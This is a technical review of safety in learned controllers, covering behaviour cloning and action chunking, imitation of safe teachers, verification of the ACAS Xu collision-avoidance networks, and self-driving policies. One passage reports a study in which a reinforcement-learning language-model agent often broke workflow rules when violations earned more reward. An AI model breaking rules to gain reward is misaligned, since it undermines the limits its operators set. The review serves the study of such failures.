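A random policy can choose between the same two actions with equal probability. One action brings x to zero and the other multiplies it by 2.4. Starting from x = 0.01, seven wrong choices in a row would take the state past a limit of 2, which happens in one run out of 128 on average. This policy would satisfy a requirement that 99% of runs be safe, but not a requirement that every run be safe.

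A deterministic policy without memory can succeed if it is allowed to be discontinuous. It divides the distances from zero into bands and switches between the two actions from each band to the next. If the action in one band is wrong, the state grows until it reaches the next band, where the other action is right, and x never exceeds 5.76 times its initial size. The bands become narrower without limit near zero, so the policy is not smooth.

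Nobody would run a robot this way, but popular methods share some of its properties. The randomness of a diffusion policy can depend on the state, and a chunked policy acts on an observation from several steps earlier. Simchowitz and colleagues treat these similarities as preliminary evidence for why the methods work.

### Why imitation still works on many robots

Behaviour cloning controls many robot arms without exponential failures. This is compatible with the lower bound, which shows only that such failures occur on some plants. Successful robot policies also rarely have the form that the first theorem covers. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 predicts and executes chunks of actions.

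*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that the classical bound doesn't support a common argument for chunking, which is that the policy makes fewer decisions. A policy that commits to ten actions at a time decides a tenth as often, but each chunk may be up to ten times as likely to contain a mistake as a single action, so the bound comes out the same.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a different reason why action chunking helps. While the policy executes a chunk of actions, it doesn't react to the state, so its feedback cannot amplify a deviation, and a stable plant has time to shrink it. If deviations shrink by 10% a step, about 12% of one remains after 20 steps. They prove that with long enough chunks, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the imitation error,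 however long the run. The policy must execute the chunk, because the lower bound still applies if it predicts many actions but replans after each one.

This guarantee holds only if the plant is stable on its own. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the joints towards them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely reduced performance. The proof also assumes that each chunk matches what some stabilising policy would do on some model of the plant, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

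Lazzati and colleagues question whether committing to a chunk is necessary. They compared chunked policies with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Under their assumptions of smooth, deterministic dynamics, the worst-case growth falls from 2ᴴ to (k + 1)^(H/k) with either chunks of length k or a delay of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, the factor drops from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee. They attribute the reduction to the use of older observations, which come from before most of the errors had accumulated.

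| Simulated tasks | Single action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

In the table, a fixed delay recovers all of the benefit of chunking on some tasks and about half on others. Running a chunk-trained policy with a new random delay at each step recovers most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, because it has learned to predict each action from observations of many different ages. Some of the gain is unrelated to stability. Human demonstrators pause, for instance when gripping a drawer handle, and a policy given only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted.

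### Measurements of the stability assumption

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether twelve simulated robot manipulation tasks were stable enough for the guarantee by Zhang and colleagues. Goyal added an error of typical size to one action and tracked the resulting deviation. In one version the remaining actions continued unchanged, and in the other the policy replanned at every step. If the trend was statistically clear, Goyal called a state stable when the deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve over the measurement window, and unstable when it grew fast enough to at least double.

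When the actions were left unchanged for 24 steps, at most 5.5% of the states in any task were stable, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest showed no clear trend. Over the first eight steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable. The deviation typically rose quickly and then levelled off, so these plants neither amplify errors without limit nor reliably remove them. Replanning often stopped the growth but seldom reduced the deviation.

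These results weaken the stability explanation for chunking but do not refute the theorem. Deviations clearly shrank over 24 steps at only a few of the states tested. At most of the others, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. The required chunk length is proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), so a plant that removes 1% of a deviation per step needs chunks about ten times as long as one that removes 10%. Goyal measured the effect of single errors, but not task success or how errors accumulate over several chunks.

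### Noise in the demonstrations

For plants that are unstable on their own, the fourth theorem leaves changing the data as the only remedy. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant executes them, but record the action that the expert intended. The noise pushes the plant off its usual path, so the recording shows how the expert brings it back. In the two-plant example, noise in u₁ would move p away from zero, and a single correction would reveal which of the two plants the expert was controlling.

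Imitation errors reach the plant through the control actions, so noise in those actions produces the largest deviations in the directions where the errors would grow fastest. The noise therefore doesn't have to cover every possible state. Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning on an equal mixture of clean and noisy runs keeps the closed-loop error at most proportional to the length of the run. The proof requires smooth dynamics, an expert that stabilises the plant, and noise below a certain size.

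Adding noise to the expert's actions did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, although the expert supplied all the data in advance and never labelled the learner's states. Recording the noisy actions as labels, instead of the expert's intended actions, ruined the policy. Adding noise this way means the learner does not have to make mistakes on the plant during training, but the expert has to work while the noise disturbs the plant. Zhang and colleagues caution that this may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

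## Safe teachers and unfamiliar tasks in linear control, quadcopter flight and software

In the research on compounding error, the expert and the learner shared one fixed task. Many learned policies instead receive a description of the task when they run, such as a destination or a written request, and engineers can train them on only some of the tasks they will face. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) examined whether a student that copies a safe teacher still matches it on tasks absent from training. The students copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teachers less accurately than the unsafe ones. Slutzky and colleagues attribute this partly to safety itself, because the safe action can depend on the task in a more complicated way than an action that only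 completes the task.

### An ordinary controller and a robust one

Their theory concerns a linear plant,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Dw(t),

where w is a disturbance and A, B and D are matrices. The controller has to keep the state near zero without using too much effort, so each run has a cost of

Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu).

With a single state variable, this becomes Σ (qx² + ru²), where q weights the deviation x and r weights the control input u. Slutzky and colleagues hold R constant and treat Q as the task.

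*Linear-quadratic control* chooses the gain K in u = Kx that minimises the average cost under random, zero-mean disturbances. It is the "unsafe" teacher only in the sense that it does not account for worst-case disturbances.

The safe teacher accounts for disturbances by choosing the gain that minimises the largest possible ratio of the run's cost to the total squared size of the disturbances. Control engineers call this *H-infinity robustness*. It limits how much disturbances can raise the run's cost, but the theory does not define a failure set.

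Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with r = 1. For a gain k, a formula by Slutzky and colleagues gives a worst-case ratio of

(q + k²) / (1 − |0.2 + k|)².

The denominator arises because repeated pushes in the same direction accumulate. If the closed-loop factor is c, a constant push of 1 eventually moves the state to 1/(1 − c). The robust controller therefore uses more effort to bring c towards zero.

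| Price of deviation, q | Ordinary gain | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | −0.015 | −0.10 |
| 0.16 | −0.028 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.068 | −0.20 |
| 1.00 | −0.101 | −0.20 |

At q = 0.16 the robust gain reaches −0.2, which cancels the old state completely. A stronger correction would overshoot, so the gain stays at −0.2 for all higher q.

### How fast the right gain changes with the task

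The *Lipschitz constant* of a mapping is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. For a curve, this is the steepest slope. If the mapping from tasks to gains has a small Lipschitz constant, similar tasks need similar gains, and a student can estimate the gain for a new task from the gains for similar tasks. In the example, the steepest slope is 0.21 for the ordinary gain and 1.25 for the robust gain, which is about six times as large.

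Slutzky and colleagues first bound the slope for the ordinary controller. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which the matrix A can lengthen a vector. Their Lemma 1 requires a stability margin, which simplifies to

‖A‖ < 1 / (1 + √2 + √2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).

The right-hand side is always below 0.42, so without control or disturbances the state must lose more than half its size at every step. The lemma then states that

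Lip(K_ordinary) ≤ 2‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).

The proof uses the Riccati equation, whose solution P determines the ordinary gain. Repeated substitution solves this equation, and under the stability margin each substitution more than halves the distance between any two candidate solutions. P can therefore change at most twice as fast as Q, which limits how fast the gain can change.

Theorem 1 compares the two controllers:

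Lip(K_robust) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_ordinary).

It requires the stability margin and two further assumptions. The first is that A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which splits the plant into independent scalar plants. The number α, between 0 and 1, is highest when the scalar plant whose state decays most slowly also responds most strongly to control and has the lowest control penalty. The second assumption is that, in a scalar plant attaining α, the next state depends on both the current state and the disturbance. The lower bound comes from the slope of that scalar plant's robust gain, which is |b|/(r(1 − |a|)) over part of its range, where a, b and r are the plant's own entries in A, B and R.

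The coefficient in the theorem grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero. When a plant has almost no memory, the ordinary gain is close to zero for every task, so its slope also approaches zero. For a scalar plant, the slope of the robust gain stays near |b|/r, but only over a range of tasks that shrinks with |a|, because the gain's magnitude never exceeds |a/b|. The Lipschitz ratio can therefore be very large even when the two controllers are almost the same.

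The coefficient falls below one if the plant has a longer memory, if control inputs have a large effect and a small penalty, or if α is small. In the scalar example it is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that the robust gain changes faster, although the gain does change six times as fast. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio for random plants. In one set, with ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the coefficient is 4.9 at ‖A‖ = 0.05 and drops below one at about ‖A‖ = 0.24. The estimated ratio stayed above one throughout this set, and also in random plants that they did not construct to meet the assumptions.

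The Lipschitz constant has two limitations as a measure of difficulty. First, it does not adjust for the size of the gains. Dividing each slope in the example by the same controller's largest gain reduces the ratio from six to three. Second, it describes only the steepest part of the mapping. For q between 0.16 and 1, the robust gain is constant while the ordinary one keeps changing, so the safe teacher would be easier to copy on those tasks.

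### Students on familiar and new tasks

The experiments measure more directly how hard copying is. In the table, the errors on training tasks come from states or runs the student had not seen.

| Student | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | Robust | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear plant | Ordinary | 1.36 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 145 |
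| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Software agent | Follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Software agent | Has no safety rules | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the linear plant and the quadcopter, the error is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. A student that always did nothing would score 10,000, so 4,018 is a relative squared error of about 40%, and 34 is about 0.3%. The robust teacher's larger gains partly explain the gap in Lipschitz constants, but they cannot by themselves explain the gap in error, because the error is measured relative to the size of the teacher's action.

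The linear plants had ten state variables, and each student learned from 800 tasks with 400 states per task. In a second version, Slutzky and colleagues trained the students on the gain matrices themselves for 64,000 tasks. On new tasks, the robust teacher's student had an error of 1,266, while the ordinary teacher's student had an error of 14. The robust teacher's student had fitted its training gains more closely, so poor fitting did not cause its larger error.

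The quadcopter was a simulated 27-gram drone that had two seconds to fly to a target. Its teachers were neural networks, two safe and one unsafe. One safe teacher learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and the other trained against an adversary that could push the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones, where copying a safe teacher produced six to eight times as much error as copying the unsafe one. The safe teachers had trained for up to 1,000 passes and the unsafe one for 200, so some of the difference may come from how the networks were trained rather than from the safety requirement.

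In the software experiment, a large language model, GPT-5.2, filled in customer records through a web browser. The safe version had rules in its prompt, such as a requirement to warn the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student, a Llama model with a billion parameters, was not given the rules and had to infer them from examples of 24 kinds of task. Slutzky and colleagues then tested it on six other kinds.

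The error here is the share of actions whose text differs in any way from the teacher's, so a correct warning in different words counts as a mistake, just as a missing warning does. The safe teacher's runs contained 14% more actions because it took extra steps to follow the rules. A student that missed all of these extra actions, and otherwise did as well as the unsafe teacher's student, would have an error of about 27%. The measured 25.9% is close to that, which suggests the extra actions account for most of the gap.

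### Imitation error and safety

These scores are all open-loop, so they do not measure how often a student enters a forbidden cube or saves personal data without a warning. Slutzky and colleagues did not compare rewards because a safety requirement changes how much reward is attainable, but counting violations would also have avoided that problem.

In the scalar plant, a large imitation error can cause only a small loss of robustness. Suppose a student of the robust teacher mistakenly uses the ordinary gain at q = 0.16. Its relative squared error is 74%, or about 7,400 on the scale of the table, well above any student's score there, but its worst-case ratio is 0.234, only 17% above the teacher's 0.200. A student could also ignore the task and always use a gain of −0.2. That mapping has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and its worst-case ratio is never more than 0.04 above the best possible,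 although the relative increase is large for q near zero.

With several state variables, several gain matrices may be equally robust, because the worst-case ratio depends only on the most vulnerable direction. Slutzky and colleagues use one standard choice as the teacher, so a student that learns a different matrix gets a worse imitation score even if it is just as robust.

The quadcopter student's error of 145, by contrast, corresponds to a typical deviation of only about 12% of the teacher's action, but that might matter a great deal when the quadcopter is flying beside a forbidden cube. The experiments are good evidence that safe teachers can be harder to copy on new tasks, but much weaker evidence about how often the resulting policies are unsafe.

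### Training on outcomes and testing on new tasks

Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, which they list as a limitation. Their result does not imply that a policy trained on outcomes would fail in the same way, because such a policy doesn't have to reproduce one teacher's choice among several safe actions.

In one recent experiment, safety learned from outcomes did carry over to new tasks. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on simulated workflows in which breaking a rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. One version received only the task reward, while another also lost a fixed amount if a run contained any violation. Both trained on tasks with limits on shared resources. Shen then ran them on 32 tasks of a different kind, where the evidence required for a release changed partway through, and measured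 violations directly. Both completed all the work, but the penalised version did so without any violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% for the other.

The comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit, because training on task reward alone can make an agent less compliant. On one kind of resource task, the original model finished without violations in 73% of runs, compared with 25% after training on task reward alone and 92% after training with the penalty. The agent's instructions also stated the rules in both training and testing, so it had to apply written rules to a new situation, whereas the software student in the imitation study had to infer them from examples. The penalised version's advantage also varied between tasks, and was 10.9 percentage points when the new tasks combined changing evidence with resource permissions.

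*Learning When to Act or Refuse* reports reductions in harmful behaviour of up to 50% on benchmarks outside the training data. Its method, MOSAIC, trains agents on comparisons between pairs of whole runs. It also makes the agent check each plan before acting or refusing, so the training may explain only part of the reduction. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) developed an algorithm that gives safety guarantees on new tasks for agents trained on a family of related tasks, and demonstrated it on grid navigation.

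Outcome training has also failed to transfer. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that learn under safety constraints on simulated diabetes treatment. Policies that met the constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new ones. The task was the same for every patient, but the plant changed because patients differ in traits, such as insulin sensitivity, that the policy cannot observe. Slutzky and colleagues nevertheless cite this result as evidence that safety fails to transfer across tasks.

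This resembles the hidden input gain in Niu and colleagues' simulations, and past measurements help here too. Kwon and colleagues added a component that predicts each patient's glucose from that patient's history and steers the policy away from actions likely to take glucose out of the healthy range. For two of the stronger algorithms, the component increased the time patients spent in that range by 13% to 14%, without retraining the policy.

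## Compressing an aircraft collision-avoidance table into neural networks

Engineers trained neural networks to reproduce the table used by ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Because the table is finite, they could train on every entry, rather than on a sample of the expert's decisions as in the earlier cases. The networks still steered simulated aircraft into near-collisions.

The networks belong to an early prototype. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe the operational system as relying on certified tables.

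### The table and the networks fitted to it

Once a second, ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five advisories about another aircraft, the *intruder*. It can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or a strong turn (3 degrees a second) to either side, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

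The designers computed the advice by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards in time. An advisory's score combines its immediate penalties, such as one for a needless alert, with the expected score of the best choices afterwards. The table's scores therefore already account for how an encounter develops, at least under the designers' model of flight.

The full calculation produced a table with hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180, the table had 120 million states with five scores each and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could hold roughly 120 megabytes.

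*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with a neural network of about 600,000 weights, which needs a thousandth of the storage but was about 50 times slower to consult. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) removed the delay by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, so that only one has to run at a time.

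The networks learned to reproduce the table's scores, and the drone follows the advisory with the highest score. Ordinary squared error is a poor loss for this because it ignores which advisory scores highest. Suppose the table gives a left turn −1.0 and a right turn −1.2. One network estimates −0.85 and −1.35, and another estimates −1.15 and −1.05. Every estimate is off by 0.15, so the two networks have the same loss, but the second would make the drone turn right when the table favours left.

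The training loss therefore weighted the errors by direction:

loss = Σ w_a (Q̂_a − Q_a)²,

where Q_a is the table's score for advisory a and Q̂_a is the network's estimate. The weight w_a is larger when the network underestimates the best advisory or overestimates any other, since those errors can change the advice. With equal weights, the large network kept the table's turn advisories in only 72% to 74% of the states that had them. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90% and 94%. Over all states the network disagreed with the table only 2% of the time, but that average is low because most states need no turn.

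### Checks on single outputs

The networks became a standard test problem for neural network verification. A typical property to verify is that the network advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex, an algorithm built to check such properties, either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

Such a proof covers one evaluation of one network. The property does not specify which way to turn or require the turn to come early enough, and a second later another network may advise something different. Turning is also slow compared with a fast aircraft's approach. A quarter turn at 1.5 degrees per second takes a minute, in which an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second covers 66,000 feet, more than the 60,760-foot range within which the system gives advice.

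Simulations run the closed loop, but they cover only a finite number of encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations therefore cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible encounter.

### Working backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to check every encounter within the networks' operating range. Their failure set contains all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They asked whether the networks' own advice could lead there from a legitimate starting state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. Their method, *backward reachability*, traces possible histories of each failure:

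1. Divide the failure set into small pieces by position, heading and speed. For each piece, also assume a last advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.
2. Run the flight equations backwards for one second under the assumed advisory. This gives every state from which the aircraft could have reached that piece.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states. Keep only the states in which a network would really have given the assumed advisory.
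4. If a remaining state lies outside the system's range, report a path to a near-collision. If no states remain, the piece is unreachable. Otherwise, go back another second.

Suppose the aircraft are 400 feet apart and the assumed last advisory was a strong right turn. If the networks would have advised a weak left turn in every possible earlier state, this history could not have happened, so the algorithm discards it.

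The second step is exact because the flight equations are linear in the aircraft's positions and velocities while the turn rate is constant. The third step would be hard for continuous inputs, so Bak and Tran round each state to the centre of a small cell before running the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. Rounding produces a slightly different controller, the *quantised* system, and a proof of safety applies only to that version.

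A collision path in the quantised system may be an artefact of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the replay produces no collision, they halve one of the cell sizes and search again. They prove that this process eventually yields either a safe quantised system or a real collision in the original system.

The analysis assumes perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight and a drone that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. These assumptions favour the networks, so a collision found under them is strong evidence of a fault. For the same reason, a proof of safety is only weak evidence that the networks would be safe with noisy sensors or a turning intruder.

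### Four collisions and a partial proof

The first attempt covered drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. This gave 1,267,200 pieces of the failure set. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of these collisions in detail.

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Advice before the near-collision |
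|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Right turns from the moment the intruder came into range |
| 114 | 1,100 | Right turns into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | Right turns throughout, though stopping the turn near the end might have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | A left turn, then a strong right turn in the last seconds |

In the first encounter, the networks advised a turn every second for 56 seconds, and the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. This advice would have satisfied a rule that required a turn whenever an intruder was approaching.

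The second is worse, because the advice caused the danger. If the drone had flown straight on, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, based on a calculation from their published starting positions and speeds. With the networks' advice, they came within 254 feet. Bak and Tran note that the usual risk score, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, can look good even if the system causes some collisions.

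After these failures, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They proved the quantised system safe for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, at every intruder speed in the range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million pieces. The proof could not extend to drone speeds between 950 and 1,000, where they found the collision at 964. In that case the aircraft started at different altitudes and were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, barely inside the failure set.

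The proved range has little practical use because nearly all of it lies above the maximum ground speed in the later ACAS X standards, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Three of the four collisions also involve an intruder faster than that, but in the fourth the intruder flies at 390 feet per second, well within the limit.

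Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch when the aircraft started at equal altitude, but only about one near-collision in every 14 batches when the starting altitudes differed. In 150 million equal-altitude simulations, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, so random testing missed the kind of failure in the table's last row.

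The assumption that the intruder flies straight greatly affects the collision rate. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran the same networks on a million random encounters with a straight-flying intruder at equal altitude and found 8 collisions. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, they found between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn.

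### Whether the compression was to blame

Bak and Tran do not report running the original table on the encounters in which the networks failed. The table might have failed in them too, so the results show that the compressed system is unsafe, but not that compression made it unsafe.

Julian and colleagues compared the two on 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. In the table below, a *reversal* is a change in the advised turn from one direction to the other.

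| Controller | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 14.7 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 18.5 | 4.8% |
| One penalty removed from the training data | 15.6 | 4.4% |
| Run-time adjustments included in training | 14.5 | 3.1% |

The first compressed version was less safe than the table, with 25% more near-collisions. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that created a sudden jump in the scores, which a smooth network could not fit well. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. The asymmetric loss caused the other problem. It widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, which weakened the effect of the small score adjustments that designers make at run time. They fixed this by training the networks to prefer whichever advisory was best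 after those adjustments.

The final networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An average over random encounters also cannot show what the table would have done in four particular ones.

In the first encounter, the table may well have had the same difficulty as the networks, since they advised a turn as soon as they could and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. The collision with the slow intruder looks more like a fault of the networks. The advice changed from left to right just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, and a table can store the same scores for both, but a network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of a scale.

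Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with operational tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states that needed no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed one. These figures probably overstate the error caused by compression, because the networks do not seem to have been fitted to these tables. The operational tables have about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the earlier table.

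The same comparison gives a reason not to treat the table as the definition of safety. Researchers had proposed ten properties that the networks should satisfy, and had proved that several of them hold for some of the 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail in at least one of the operational tables. A network that reproduced those tables perfectly would violate the same properties.

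Tables can also be compressed without introducing any error. A *binary decision diagram* stores a table as a branching series of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to identical results. Using these diagrams reduced each of the five tables from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing the advisory in any state. However, the diagrams keep only the best advisory and discard the scores, which the system needs when it has to consider several intruders at once.

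### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues' *Safety Net* combines a network with a small lookup table of exceptions. To build it, engineers run the trained network on every state in the original table and record the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In use, the system rounds the current state to the nearest one in the original table. If that state is among the exceptions, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

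The combined system agrees with the original table in every state the table lists. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had introduced, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| System | States the network gets right | Networks | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
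| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Smaller networks trained only to pick the best advisory typically needed a list of exceptions at least ten times shorter than networks trained to reproduce all the scores. However, networks trained only to pick the best advisory do not preserve the scores, and neither do the decision diagrams.

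Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but their simplified tables are much smaller. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million states and the vertical one 36.5 million. Storing the best advisory for each state in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take. They estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They caution that their sizes do not carry over to a full-scale table, and it remains open whether the method would save space there.

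"100% correct" means only that the Safety Net agrees with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the Safety Net gives the same advice. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, which excludes the speed differences that caused the collisions Bak and Tran found.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

A failed closed-loop check can also show where to change the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO changes the actions in selected cells before deployment, whereas a safety filter overrides actions at run time.

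ReachECO works forwards from the starting states. At each step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, and usually some it could not. If this set touches the failure set, the algorithm looks for a different action at the last step before the failure. Often none works, because by then the system has left its safe set. The algorithm then goes back one step and looks for an action that can be followed by two safe steps, then goes back another and looks for three, and so on.

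Fixing different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for a single assignment that fixes all the failures and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the forward check from the earliest step that the changes affect. If it returns a repaired controller, no run from the starting states enters the failure set within the period checked, provided the model of the plant is correct. In some cases the guarantee extends to all future time. If the algorithm finds no repair, it reports the result as unknown.

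Kresse and colleagues tested this on cruise control, where a car must not hit the one in front. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for all future time. Given the exact boundary beyond which braking comes too late, it took about 2 seconds and changed the action in 8% of cells. Given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds and changed the action in 13%. Retraining the controllers on the failures that a verifier found, with the braking boundary supplied, also produced certified controllers but changed the action in 97% of cells.

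On a simulated spacecraft-docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. A third controller, for a car moving in two dimensions, had no failures in 1,000 random runs, yet the verifier could not certify it until 39 cells were changed. Some of those cells may have contained rare failures that the runs missed, and others may have been harmless, because the verifier's sets include states the car can never reach. Bak and Tran could distinguish real failures from false alarms by replaying each suspected aircraft collision on the original networks.

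Kresse and colleagues did not test ReachECO on ACAS Xu, and its search takes much more computation when the causes of a failure lie many steps earlier. In the ACAS Xu encounters, the first turn came about a minute, or more than 50 decisions, before the near-collision. The cruise-control repairs that started without the braking boundary already required searching at least 11 steps ahead, which was too far to try more than one alternative action per step.

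## Self-driving policies trained on outcomes as well as imitation

Engineers ran the ACAS Xu table on every possible input, but this is impossible for a driving policy because each input describes a whole traffic scene. Developers have mostly trained driving policies to imitate recordings of human drivers, which seldom show a recovery from danger. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) added penalties based on what happens when the policy itself drives. This reduced failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone.

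### Imitation with a penalty for collisions

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The simulator placed the car at the start of a segment and the policy drove it, while other road users repeated their recorded movements. The training objective has one term for these runs and one for the human recordings:

maximise E_runs[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] + λ E_recordings[log π(a | s)].

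The first term adds up a reward R over each run. Each step counts for γ = 0.92 times as much as the one before, so a penalty 25 steps ahead has about an eighth of the weight of an immediate one. The second term is a form of behaviour cloning. It rises as the policy π gives more probability to the action a that the human took in state s, and λ sets its weight.

The reward is the sum of two penalties:

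R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car half a metre from another is therefore penalised 0.5 at every step, even before any contact. When Lu and colleagues penalised only actual failures, the policy failed more often. They left the rest of driving, such as choosing a lane, to the imitation term.

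The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, as rated by a model that predicts collisions and near misses. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, ordinary scenarios | Distance compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
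| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The 38% reduction is relative to a method that already imitates in closed loop, and the reduction relative to plain behaviour cloning is 55%. In ordinary scenarios, adding the reward brought no clear benefit over closed-loop imitation. The combined policy also covered less distance than either imitation-only policy, which may partly explain why it was safer. However, a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large rise in failures.

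Replayed traffic complicates the comparison because it doesn't brake to avoid the car, as a real driver might. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

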